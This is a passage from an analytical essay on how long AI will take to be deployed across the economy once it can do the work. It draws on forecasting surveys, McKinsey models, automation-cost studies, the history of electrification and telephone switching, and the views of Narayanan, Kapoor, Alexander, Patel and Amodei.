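| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 24.2% | 62.0% |
| No scenario assumed | | 2.5% | 10.1% | 40.0% |

Weighting the three growth forecasts by their probabilities gives 0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3, or about 2.5%, which matches the forecast the economists gave when nobody told them to assume a scenario. (It needn't match exactly, because medians don't average this way.)

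Their 10.1% for assisted hours in 2030 is well below the 18% from LEAP's experts, even though this study used a higher 2024 estimate (3.35%). Economists in LEAP answered much like its other experts, so profession alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The two panels were different people, recruited separately, and a gap this large is a reason not to rely heavily on either number.

### Modest growth with very capable AI

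The groups' longer-term forecasts differ mainly for the rapid scenario. Labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

| Group | Growth per year, 2045–49 | The same, if rapid | Participation, 2050 | The same, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
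| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Participation falls partly because the population is aging. To estimate AI's part, Karger and colleagues compared the economists' scenarios for 2050, in which participation falls to 55.0% if AI progress is rapid and 59.2% if it is slow. With about 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, the difference of 4.2 percentage points is roughly 11 million people, which they round down to 10 million. Most of these people would have stopped looking for work, because even in the rapid scenario the economists expected unemployment of only 6% in 2050, and the AI experts expected 8%.

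If the economists are right, the extra percentage point of growth in the rapid scenario would make US output 25% larger in 2050 than in their overall forecast. But 3.5% is still below the 4.06% that the United States averaged between 1951 and 1973. Some of the literature on advanced AI discusses growth of around 30% a year, and no group's median is close to that, including the AI experts'.

The most common explanation in the economists' written answers was that the technology would spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity and personal computers did. Their forecasts of use are consistent with this. In the rapid scenario, AI can do most cognitive and physical work by 2030 as cheaply as people can, yet they expected it to assist in only about a quarter of work hours that year. They expected 38% of work hours to still involve no generative AI in 2050. Superforecasters expected less use, putting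 the assisted share in 2050 at 33%. These forecasts are the closest thing in the two studies to an expert estimate of the deployment lag, and they imply a lag of decades.

However, the question counts only hours that people work. If AI takes over a paralegal's job completely, the paralegal's hours disappear from the total and no longer count as assisted. The jobs that remain may be the ones where AI helps least. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected care and service occupations to make up 57% of the labor force by 2050, compared with about 46% in 2025. A low share of assisted hours could therefore mean that AI has spread slowly, or that it has replaced people in the jobs where it is most useful. The participation forecasts limit the second explanation, because a fall of about four points due to AI, though large, leaves most of today's workforce in place.

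Growth could also be modest for reasons other than slow adoption. The economists mentioned trade wars, climate change, lower immigration, and shortages of energy, chips and data centers. Even if firms adopted AI everywhere, output could still depend on something AI cannot speed up. Karger and colleagues also suspect that participants kept their forecasts too close to historical data because the survey displayed it prominently. Participants may also have found it hard to take the rapid scenario seriously for eight hours if they thought it had a 14% chance of happening.

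The medians also don't show how uncertain the economists were. For growth in the late 2040s under the rapid scenario, their median 10th percentile was 1.0% and their median 90th percentile was 7.0%. The typical economist thus saw a real chance that growth would be lower than it is today despite very capable AI, and a real chance that it would nearly triple.

### Which disagreement is larger

Because participants gave both kinds of forecast, Karger and colleagues could estimate how much each matters. They fitted a probability distribution to every economist's growth forecast for 2025–29, pooled the distributions, and split the total variance into four parts:

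| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Economists expecting different growth in the same scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% |
| Economists disagreeing about which scenario will occur | 0.3% |

These economists disagree much more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it is coming. Only the 16.1% and the 0.3% measure disagreement between people, and the first is about fifty times as large as the second. For participation in 2050, the two shares are 39.7% and 0.2%. Cunningham, another researcher on AI's economic effects, had argued in 2025 that the opposite was true, with forecasters mostly agreeing about the economics and disagreeing about the AI.

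The method somewhat overstates disagreement about the economy. It separates only the rapid scenario from the other two combined, so disagreement about whether progress will be slow or moderate is counted as disagreement about the economy. The effect is probably small, because the economists' growth forecasts for those two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart. The scenarios are also broad, so two people who both assume "rapid" progress may have different machines in mind. The written answers suggest, though, that most pictured something similar, with somewhat faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

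A more serious limit is who took part. Three-quarters of the economists gave the rapid scenario a chance of 20% or less, so the panel contained few people who expect it. The 0.3% doesn't measure the dispute about the technology between almost everyone in this sample and the head of an AI company who is nearly certain of rapid progress. The team contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 completed the survey. The economists who did were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited. Reweighting them by experience and region made little difference, but non-response is an even bigger concern here than in ESPAI.

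A later comparison supports the main finding. In February 2026, LEAP's panelists gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than this study's participants had, but made much the same economic forecasts. If views about AI's abilities drove the economic forecasts, one would expect those forecasts to differ too.

Even so, the method separates ability from all other factors, and diffusion is only one of them. Two economists who expect different growth in the rapid scenario may disagree about how fast firms will adopt AI, or only about energy supply, new jobs or government policy. To isolate diffusion, a survey would have to fix the scenario, ask about use and report the full spread of answers. The question about assisted hours could do this, but Karger and colleagues report only the median answers in their main results.

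### McKinsey's two dates

*A Future That Works* (McKinsey Global Institute, 2017) gives separate dates for when machines could do work and when they would be used for it, based on a model rather than a survey. It divides jobs into more than 2,000 activities and models four stages for each: a machine becomes technically able to do the activity, someone turns that ability into a product, the product becomes cheaper than the worker, and users adopt it.

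The institute concluded that technology already demonstrated in 2017 could automate about half of the time people spend at paid work. It expected automation to reach half of work activities around 2055, give or take 20 years, which is about 38 years later, with a range of 18 to 58. *The Economic Potential of Generative AI* (2023) raised the share of work time that existing technology could automate to between 60% and 70%. It also moved the date for half of activities earlier, to between 2030 and 2060. The midpoint, 2045, is 22 years after the report, with a range of 7 to 37.

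The ranges are wide because every stage adds uncertainty. For the last stage alone, the institute found that 25 earlier technologies took between about eight and 28 years to go from commercial availability to 90% adoption. Its midpoint also moved a decade earlier in six years, after one unexpected advance in AI. McKinsey sells advice on how to automate, so it has an interest in clients believing that automation is near and that they need to prepare for it. The model is still a useful example of how to keep the dates apart. But it starts before the feasibility date, because a demonstrated technology may not yet be a product or cheaper than a worker. The deployment lag begins only once the first three stages are complete, so on McKinsey's assumptions it is shorter than 38 or 22 years.

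## The case that deployment will take decades

The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey expected modest growth even from very capable AI, most often because they thought it would be adopted slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for slow adoption in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI's effects to be profound but slow to arrive.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on AI progress slowing down. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in August 2025, interest in their essay surged, and they warned new readers that they might have misunderstood it. In a guide on their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that AI's impact will be gradual "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". By the same logic, a breakthrough should not make anyone more skeptical of their view.

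### Four stages, each with its own speed

The essay divides the path from the laboratory to everyday use into four stages: *invention*, *innovation*, *adoption* and *diffusion*. Innovation here means turning a method into a product, and diffusion may require new laws, new norms and new ways of running a firm. Methods can improve suddenly, but the economy changes only after the later stages, each of which has its own speed limits.

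The essay uses the bar exam to illustrate the gap between test scores and useful products. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10%, but the exam tests knowledge of the law, which language models retrieve well, and leaves out much of what lawyers do. Reliability also takes time. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed driving in more realistic conditions, which produced better data. By Narayanan and Kapoor's count, that loop took over two decades, because developers could expand the driving in each round only as far as safety allowed.

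Most of this delay comes before the feasibility date, because a car that cannot yet drive safely cannot do the work. Narayanan and Kapoor count their decades from the invention, whereas the deployment lag starts only once a competitive product could exist. Historians of technology usually count from the invention too, and some famous delays look much shorter when counted from a later date.

The essay's boldest claim about diffusion is that it lags decades behind innovation in fields where decisions can badly hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime or a child will suffer abuse. Most of these rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none uses a transformer, the design behind today's language models. The claim may be right, but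 a court might also have kept its old formula because newer methods predict crime little better, in which case it has not been slow to adopt anything useful.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe their forecast in *AI as Normal Technology* as the median outcome, but they attach no probabilities to it and leave out military AI. When members of the *AI 2027* team ask them what the world will look like in 2027, they answer that it will look pretty much like 2025.

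### A task that is possible but not worth automating

A machine that can do a task may still cost more than the person who does it now. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a small bakery. Five bakers earn $48,000 a year each, and checking the quality of ingredients makes up about 6% of their duties. A camera and a trained vision system could do the checking and save about $14,400 a year in wages.

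The bakery's savings fall far short of the cost of a custom system, which the study puts at $1,765,000 for the initial engineering and $242,840 a year for maintenance. If the system lasts five years and future dollars are discounted by 5% a year, as the study assumes, the engineering costs $2.87 million in today's money and the bakery saves $65,500. Computing costs far less, at most $240 a year for this bakery, or about $800 over the five years.

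Nearly all of the cost is therefore fixed, meaning that it is the same for one bakery as for a thousand. If N identical bakeries share one system, automation pays when

N × (wages saved per bakery − computing per bakery) > fixed cost

N × ($65,500 − $800) > $2,870,000

N > 44.4

The system costs a single bakery more than 40 times what it saves in bakers' wages, but for a chain of 45, it costs slightly less than it saves. Svanberg and colleagues call this break-even point the *minimum viable scale*. Including the cost of collecting pictures of spoiled food would raise it, and counting the bakers' benefits as well as their wages would lower it.

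They made the same comparison for 414 visual tasks in US businesses outside farming. For each task, they asked people who knew the work how accurate it had to be, estimated the cost of a system that accurate, and compared that cost with what firms of different sizes pay for the task. The tasks that firms would find worthwhile to automate account for only 23% of the pay for visual tasks. Even a firm with 5,000 employees, larger than 99.9% of US firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work.

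These results are from 2024, and prices have changed since. The computing price dates from April 2023, and the engineering figures come from a case study published in 2021. Firms can also now start from general models that need little or no custom training for some tasks. The study did include a "bare-bones" case with free data, free computing and only a small engineering team, in which the bakery system needs 12 bakeries instead of 45 and the share of pay worth automating rises from 23% to 49%. The increase is fairly small because so much visual work is made up of small amounts of many different tasks in small firms.

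Scale matters more than price. If a single system did each task for the whole country, automation would already be worthwhile for 88% of the pay. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, reach an even sharper contrast with a newer model from the same group at MIT, which lets firms automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. When every firm builds its own systems, 10.8% of the pay for visual tasks is worth automating, mostly in part. When all firms in an industry group share a system, the figure is 96.7%. (The drop from 23% to 10.8% reflects a different model, so it doesn't mean that automation has become less attractive since 2024.)

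Li and colleagues argue that partial automation is often cheapest in the long run, because the last few points of accuracy cost far more than the first. Their results support this mainly for firms that build their own systems. If one system serves the whole economy, full automation is cheapest for work that accounts for 95.8% of the pay.

For most visual work, the feasibility date has passed only if firms share systems. The remaining delay is the time it takes to get them to share, which Svanberg and colleagues expect to be long. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find cancer in ultrasound images, firms may refuse to give their data to an outside supplier, and somebody has to sell the service to each firm. In their simulations, automation takes decades to reach its full potential if the reach of shared systems grows by 5% a year, but a large part of it happens within ten years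 if the reach grows by 20% a year.

The results are just as sensitive to how fast costs fall. If systems get 50% cheaper every year, individual firms would find half of visual work worth automating by 2026, but if they get only 10% cheaper every year, the share would still be below half in 2042. The study therefore supports a lag of decades only if we already expect costs to fall slowly and shared services to spread slowly. Svanberg and colleagues also acknowledge that language models transfer between settings much better than vision systems, which makes fixed costs a weaker obstacle for office work than for bakeries.

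### Factories built for steam

The electric motor is the standard example of a technology whose benefits came late. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, used it to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity by the end of the 1980s. Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*, give the horsepower of US factories by source, and the share delivered by electric motors can be calculated from their figures.

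| Year | Share of factory power from electric motors |
|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1914 | 39% |
| 1919 | 55% |
| 1929 | 82% |

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned heavy shafts and belts that drove all the machines. The first owners to electrify mostly kept the shafts and belts and used a motor to turn each section of shaft. This system, known as group drive, saved little. The large gains came with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-story building with its machines arranged in the order of the work. A fault or a change in one department no longer stopped the whole plant. The move from shafts and belts to individual motors ran from about 1880 to 1930 (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*).

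Productivity growth picked up with the new factory layout rather than with the motor. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that output per unit of labor and capital in US manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for some three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. The growth rate rose in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that using AI will require the same kind of rebuilding. Suppose a company spends two days drafting a contract and 18 days waiting for people to read and approve it. AI that drafts instantly cuts the total from 20 days to 18. To save more, the company has to change who approves contracts and what they check, and it can only find out which checks it needs by trying. In their AI as Normal Technology guide, they report that the steps AI speeds up are seldom the ones that hold up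 the work, because earlier software already sped up whatever was easy.

Existing equipment causes a separate delay. Suppose a steam drive costs $60,000 a year to run and $25,000 a year to buy, while an electric one costs $40,000 to run and $30,000 to buy. Someone building a new factory has to buy one or the other, and chooses electricity, which costs $70,000 a year in total instead of $85,000. Someone who already owns a working steam drive pays only the $60,000 to run it, and so keeps it until it wears out. If drives last 30 years and their ages are evenly spread, electricity takes 15 years to reach half the factories, even if every new drive is electric.

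David and Wright consider this the main reason for the slow pace before the 1920s, but they also describe other changes that had little to do with factories. The real price of electricity from regional utilities fell substantially after 1914–17. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and by the 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to other prices than a decade earlier, which gave firms more reason to save labor. The 1920s were also a good time to raise money for new plants.

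The length of the lag therefore depends on when we start counting. Motors supplied 82% of factory power in 1929, 47 years after Edison's power station opened. But if electric drive became competitive for the typical factory only when the price of power fell, widespread deployment took about 15 years. That figure is probably too low, because motors already supplied 39% of factory power in 1914 and must have been worth buying for many owners by then. Still, a good part of the delay was a wait for cheap electricity, and a forecast of AI's deployment lag should not include the equivalent wait.

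Old equipment should also matter less for AI in offices, which needs little more than the computers already there. It matters more for robots and vehicles, and for large systems that must keep running while they are replaced. Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone involved knows the consequences of the delay.

### Seventy years of switchboards

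Telephone operators did one narrow task, connecting callers by hand at a switchboard, and inventors had found a mechanical way to do it by the 1880s. But AT&T, the largest US firm for most of the twentieth century, kept using operators, who at one point made up more than half of its workforce. According to Conversable Economist's *Telephone operators the elimination of a job* (2024), AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919 and finished phasing out switchboard operators in 1978.

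In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) examine why this took nearly a century. They found that the operators' task affected almost everything else the company did. If a machine connects the calls, for instance, customers need telephones with dials and have to learn to use them, and the company needs another way to record what each call costs. AT&T began to automate only after it had adapted the machines and its own organization to work together. Even then, the machines were profitable only in larger markets, for the same reason that the vision system needs 45 bakeries. They spread as the technology improved and the areas they served grew.

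Jobs are even harder than single tasks to separate from the work around them, because most jobs contain more than one task. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Karen Levy's research on truck drivers. Besides driving, truckers inspect their vehicles, keep food cold, secure loads, deal with paperwork and talk to customers. Levy expects machines to take over these parts of the job much later than highway driving, if at all.

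AT&T's deployment lag, like Waymo's, depends on the threshold. Feigenbaum and Gross report in *Answering the Call of Automation* that the company mechanized over half of the US network between 1920 and 1940. AT&T took about 21 years from the first installation in 1919 to reach half of the network, and 59 years to replace the last operator. At least some of the three decades before 1919 came before the feasibility date, because the machines of the 1880s were not ready for a network like AT&T's.

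AT&T may have been faster or slower than a typical industry would be. It controlled most of the network, so it did not have to persuade thousands of separate firms to change, but it also had few competitors who could take its customers if it waited.

### Safety, law and liability

Epic, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, developed a tool to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor trace the failure to one input, which recorded whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In the test data, the tool could often "predict" sepsis because a doctor had already noticed it and begun treatment, a clue that is missing when a warning would be most useful.

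Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that developers cannot foresee every condition of use, so high-stakes users have to gather evidence in real settings. This takes a long time when errors must be very rare. If a tool handles n cases without a fatal error, one can be 95% confident that its fatal error rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a hospital therefore needs about 30,000 cases without a fatal error, which would take 30 years at 1,000 cases a year. Thirty such hospitals could pool their results and finish in one year, but they would probably have to start again if the developer substantially changed the model during that year.

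The sepsis tool is weaker evidence that hospitals actually wait for such results, because they were already using it when its fault was discovered.

Regulators can require a delay before AI is deployed. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. Regulators can also withdraw permission, as they did with Waymo's rival Cruise. Narayanan and Kapoor see the loss of that license as a big part of why Cruise fell behind.

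Liability affects even uses that no regulator has to approve. A doctor who follows bad advice from a chatbot may face a malpractice suit, and the chatbot's developer may not share the blame. In their AI as Normal Technology guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this is one reason doctors use AI freely to transcribe notes but much more cautiously to make diagnoses. For an individual doctor, AI that is slightly better than human judgment may not be worth the legal risk, even if patients would benefit on average. Courts and insurers could change this, but they usually act case by case, after someone has been harmed.

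How many years the law will add is hard to predict because governments can change it. Narayanan and Kapoor want strict rules for high-stakes uses, though they take seriously the concern that existing rules are already too onerous. They describe their view as "as much a prescription as a prediction". A government that feared falling behind a rival could require less evidence before allowing a use, so their forecast for medicine or aviation depends partly on political decisions.

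### People who would lose by it

A cheap, safe and legal system may still go unused because the people it would replace, or their managers, resist it. Svanberg and colleagues cite earlier research on how workers have resisted having their tasks automated and how companies resist change in general. They doubt that any outside supplier could win more than a fraction of the market for a given task.

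The telephone operators had good reason to resist. Feigenbaum and Gross compared US cities that switched to dialing at different times and used linked census records to follow individual women. Automation did not reduce overall employment among the young women who entered the labor market afterwards, because clerical and service jobs grew. But women who were already operators when their city switched were more likely to have lower-paying work or no job ten years later. The operators could see these large losses coming, and some of the people who gained had not yet started work, so they could hardly campaign for the change.

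This shows a motive for resistance but doesn't show how much delay resistance causes. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that AT&T was slow because its operations depended on each other, and operators had little power to stop a company of that size. Doctors and lawyers have considerably more power to resist because their professional bodies help decide who may practice and what counts as practice. Resistance would probably add more delay in those professions, but this mechanism has less direct evidence than the others.

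### What the 45-year average measures

Case studies can exaggerate delays, because slow and puzzling cases attract more historians than quick ones. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) avoids some of this bias by covering 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It found that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

It would be easy to take this for the time a technology needs to come into wide use, but their *adoption lag* is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. They infer it from the shape of the data. For a given technology, the curves that show its use over time look similar from one country to another, except that each curve starts earlier or later and runs higher or lower. In simplified form,

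use in country c in year t = A(c) + f(t − D(c))

where f is the common curve. D(c) moves the curve sideways and gives the adoption lag. A(c) moves it up or down and gives the *intensity* of use, which Comin and Mestieri, in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), added to the model and estimated for 25 technologies. If two countries get the telephone in the same year but one ends up with ten times as many telephones per person, they have the same adoption lag and very different intensities.

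The 45-year period therefore starts and ends too early to be a good estimate of the deployment lag. It starts at the invention, which may precede a competitive product by decades, and ends when the technology arrives, which may be decades before most people use it. The figure is also an average over all countries, many of them poor, so it is weak evidence of how long the richest ones took.

Adoption lags have also become shorter. Comin and Hobijn found that countries adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extends the analysis to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, and finds an average lag of 41 years, with shorter lags for newer technologies. It also finds that developing economies use technologies about half as intensively as advanced ones, so a technology can reach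 a country quickly without being widely used there.

For AI, the adoption lag in this sense is already close to over in much of the world, because anyone with a phone and an internet connection can open a chatbot soon after its release. How intensively people will use AI, and for what, remains uncertain, and we can't infer either from an average of arrival times. The 45-year figure is therefore not evidence that AI will take 45 years to spread.

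### Whether AI could install itself

A capable AI system might make the changes a firm needs in order to use it, for example by writing the software that connects it to the firm's records. Electric motors could not redesign factories, and mechanical switches could not reorganize AT&T. If AI can make such changes, the historical delays may be a poor guide to how long its deployment will take.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside AI systems, so better AI does not remove them. They apply this argument even to a world in which progress in methods "can be arbitrarily sped up". Licensing rules, malpractice law and professional bodies' reluctance to give up their members' work do not change just because a model improves. Air traffic control illustrates their point, since it has remained out of date for reasons that have little to do with a lack of better technology.

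Their second reply is that much of what an organization knows is not written down, so a developer cannot simply train a model on it. Each industry, and for complex work perhaps each firm, has to learn from use, through its own rounds of trial and correction. Privacy rules and trade secrets limit how far one firm's experience can help another. Some knowledge also requires experiments on people, such as drug trials, which societies limit for good reasons.

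Habits change slowly too, even when a product reaches everyone at once. Narayanan and Kapoor say that "deployment is not diffusion", using "deployment" to mean only that a product is available. As an example, Narayanan said in a conversation published by O'Reilly that about a year after OpenAI began releasing models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users used them on a given day.

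The reply about institutions is convincing where deployment requires somebody's consent or a fixed amount of calendar time. A trial that has to follow patients for two years takes two years, however good the AI that designed it, unless the regulator accepts a shorter one. The reply about learning is less convincing, because new employees also arrive without a firm's unwritten knowledge and most of them pick up enough of it within months. The need to learn it would add decades only if AI systems remained much worse than people at learning on the job, or if firms kept them away from the situations where people learn.

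Better AI could help most by lowering costs, because engineering makes up nearly all of the bakery system's price. In Svanberg and colleagues' model, an 80% cut in engineering costs would raise the share of visual work worth automating from 23% to at most 33%, which suggests that cheaper engineering alone is not enough. But a general system that needed no custom engineering would have almost no fixed cost, so even the five-person bakery could afford it.

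In a footnote to their AI as Normal Technology guide, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI becomes able to improve itself. Their case would probably hold longest in medicine and aviation, where new systems need permission and evidence from use. It is weaker for routine office work such as drafting emails or preparing slides, because this work rarely needs a license or a trial and a firm can correct most mistakes before they do harm.

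## The case that the gap will be short

In an Astral Codex Ten post of June 11, 2026, Scott Alexander estimated the length of his "diffusion gap", the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. The gap includes the time needed to release the system, get past regulators and train it for each use. He gives a 25% chance that it lasts less than three years and a 50% chance that it lasts less than ten.

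Those numbers still leave an even chance of ten years or more. Alexander declines to give a 75% figure because he thinks other changes will have made the idea of diffusion obsolete by then. (In most of the futures he imagines, superhuman AI arrives before ordinary AI has finished spreading.)

### Where the ten years come from

Alexander estimates that PCs took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. By almost any measure, he thinks, AI is catching on more quickly than PCs did at a comparable point, and he cites how rapidly the companies that sell it have increased their revenue. He therefore estimates a gap of ten years for AI. He calls this estimate naive and half-jokingly defends it as one that experts on diffusion won't object to too strongly.

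Alexander gives no source for the 20 years. A bigger problem with the comparison is that a job counts as using a PC when a person does the job with one, but the diffusion gap ends only when AI does half of the jobs itself. If every accountant in a firm consulted a chatbot and still did all the accounts, AI would be as widely used there as the PC, but the gap would be no closer to ending. The PC's history is therefore a poor guide to Alexander's endpoint unless AI that can do whole jobs spreads differently from AI that assists with them.

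Revenue shows that customers find today's AI worth paying for, but a few large buyers can account for much of that revenue. Two corporate customers provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* also reports that the company's quarterly growth fell from 145% to 45% in the third quarter of 2026, though 45% a quarter would still more than quadruple revenue in a year.

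Regulation accounts for much of the probability that Alexander gives to a gap of more than three years, and for almost all of what he gives to more than ten. His numbers imply that AI would almost certainly take over work that needs nobody's permission within a decade of being able to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that regulation can slow AI down for a long time, but they disagree with him about how long firms take to reorganize. AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* argues that even AGI would not shock the economy, because diffusion takes decades, much of it spent reorganizing firms. Alexander thinks reorganization will almost never take more than ten years.

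He also doubts that regulation will hold AI up for very long, because it has delayed Waymo by only about five years. He doesn't say which years he is counting. Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix five years after its driverless ride in Austin, but it was also improving its cars during that time, so regulators probably caused only part of the wait.

### How AI could install itself

Alexander's main argument for a short gap is that AGI could itself do the work needed to adopt it. A firm that adopted computers needed an IT department, security experts and specialist software, and might not have wanted to pay for all of them. With AGI, a firm could sign a contract one day and have the AI start connecting itself to the firm's systems the next.

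Suppose an insurer wants AI to handle its claims. The system reads the insurer's manuals and past claims to learn how the staff make decisions. It then writes the software that links it to the claims database, and tests itself by deciding a few thousand old claims and comparing its decisions with the staff's. It proposes which records it should be able to open, watches for intrusions, drafts the compliance department's paperwork, and teaches the staff how to check its work. All of this is skilled office work, so a system that can do most office jobs should be able to do most of it.

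People do this work today. In May 2026 OpenAI set up a subsidiary, the OpenAI Deployment Company, to put its own engineers inside customers' organizations. In a typical project, according to OpenAI (2026), the engineers look for where AI would be most valuable, choose a few workflows with the customer's managers, and build and test systems that connect OpenAI's models to the customer's data, tools and controls. The subsidiary had more than $4 billion to invest and was to start with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists from a firm it was buying. By July a second purchase was set to bring the number of engineers into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).

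With so few engineers, most customers have to wait. If each customer needed five engineers for six months, 150 engineers could serve 60 customers a year, and they would need 33 years to reach the more than 2,000 businesses that the subsidiary's partners sponsor. Software that could do the engineers' job would end this wait, because OpenAI could run as many copies as it had chips for.

*The real AI deploys itself*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that skilled people can already remove many of the obstacles that slow AI adoption, but there are too few of them. Copies of a sufficiently capable system would work as consultants, salespeople and lobbyists, in whatever numbers its owner wanted, and could share what they learned. Firms would have a strong reason to adopt it, since their competitors would be doing the same.

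### A remote worker made of software

Factory owners had to rebuild their plants to get the most out of electric motors. A firm that already employs people remotely may not need a comparable change to use AI well. A remote employee needs an account, a manager, and access to the firm's messages and files, and an AI system that can operate an ordinary computer could use the same arrangements.

In February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put a similar argument to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Firms hire people all the time and pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages, even though hiring is slow and risky. An AI could read all of a firm's messages and documents in minutes, and a firm that was happy with one copy could add more without the risk of a bad hire. Patel concluded that "diffusion is cope", meaning that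 people use slow diffusion as an excuse when a model can't do the work.

If he is right, much of what looks like a deployment lag is a limit on what AI can do. A firm that keeps hiring people for a job has probably found that AI can't yet do it, so the feasibility date still lies ahead. This makes a short gap more plausible, but it also means the gap starts later.

Patel's experience supports this reading. He has spent years trying to build AI tools for tasks such as picking the best clips from a transcript, but he still hires people to do those tasks. He said that the models do perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job, and that he cannot teach them to do better the way he teaches a human editor, who spends months learning what he and his audience like.

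Amodei replied that AI may not need to learn as people do. A model that can take in a million tokens (word fragments) at once can absorb what would take a person days or weeks to read, and he has not heard many customers complain that Anthropic's coding tool is new to their company. Patel pointed out that programming is unusual because the code records most of what a newcomer needs to know. That is a good objection, since few other jobs leave such a complete record. Amodei guessed that in one to three years AI would match an editor with six months' experience, though he called this a hunch with about even odds.

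A software worker that fits into an existing office may bring only modest gains at first, as electric motors did in factories that kept their shafts and belts. It might save more than the motors did, because it replaces a salary, but it would not shorten the wait for other people's approval. AI could therefore do a large share of office work some years before output rises much.

### What would still take time

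However capable the system, it can speed up only the part of an installation that consists of work. If the skilled work takes W months for people, AI does it s times as fast, and waiting for other people takes H months, the total is

T = H + W/s

For an insurer with 18 months of work and six months of waiting, AI that works ten times as fast cuts the total from 24 months to 7.8. For a hospital with the same amount of work and a five-year trial, the total falls only from 78 months to 61.8. (Programmers know this as Amdahl's law.)

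Existing contracts are one reason a firm may wait to adopt advanced AI. It may have just hired an outside company to process its payroll for five years, and it is still bound by that agreement if a cheaper machine becomes available. If all such contracts last five years and their ages are evenly spread, half of them come up for renewal within two and a half years. Contracts like these therefore lengthen the gap by years, not decades.

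Trust is harder to quantify. Observer's *Dario Amodei's Anthropic IPO Faces a Test Beyond the A.I. Market* (2026) points out that when a model makes a mistake, the company that deployed it is responsible for the consequences. About 80 of the 261 pages in Anthropic's prospectus for investors describe what can go wrong. AI could run many tests to reassure a customer, but people or an independent system would have to check the results, because a careful manager would not let a system certify its own safety.

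Even a remote worker made of software needs physical equipment, because it runs on chips. Amodei told Patel that a data center takes a year or two to build, so AI companies must order computing power before they know how fast customers will adopt AI. He said Anthropic's revenue would reach $1 trillion a year at the end of 2027 if it kept growing tenfold a year. But if he bought enough computing power for that and revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, the company would inevitably go bankrupt. He therefore buys less than the fastest growth would require.

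This caution limits how fast AI can spread. If every insurer and law firm wanted a thousand software workers in the same year, there would not be enough computers to run them, because developers had not risked planning for that much demand. According to Observer, Anthropic says in its prospectus that a shortage of computing power, not of buyers, limits its business today.

### What developers say about the speed

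Amodei told Patel that he expects AI capability and diffusion to follow two fast exponential curves, with diffusion depending on capability. He expects AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast". He had a hunch, at about even odds, that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within one to two years, or perhaps three, and was 90% confident that it would exist within ten. Trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years later. He could imagine a five-year delay before that revenue but was skeptical that it would take so long.

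He had given separate dates for the two a few weeks earlier. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as writing that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years, while AI "more capable than everyone" may arrive in only one to two. The first range repeats a forecast he made in 2025. It isn't a date for widespread deployment, since it covers only entry-level jobs and doesn't specify how much of a job AI must take over for the job to count as disrupted.

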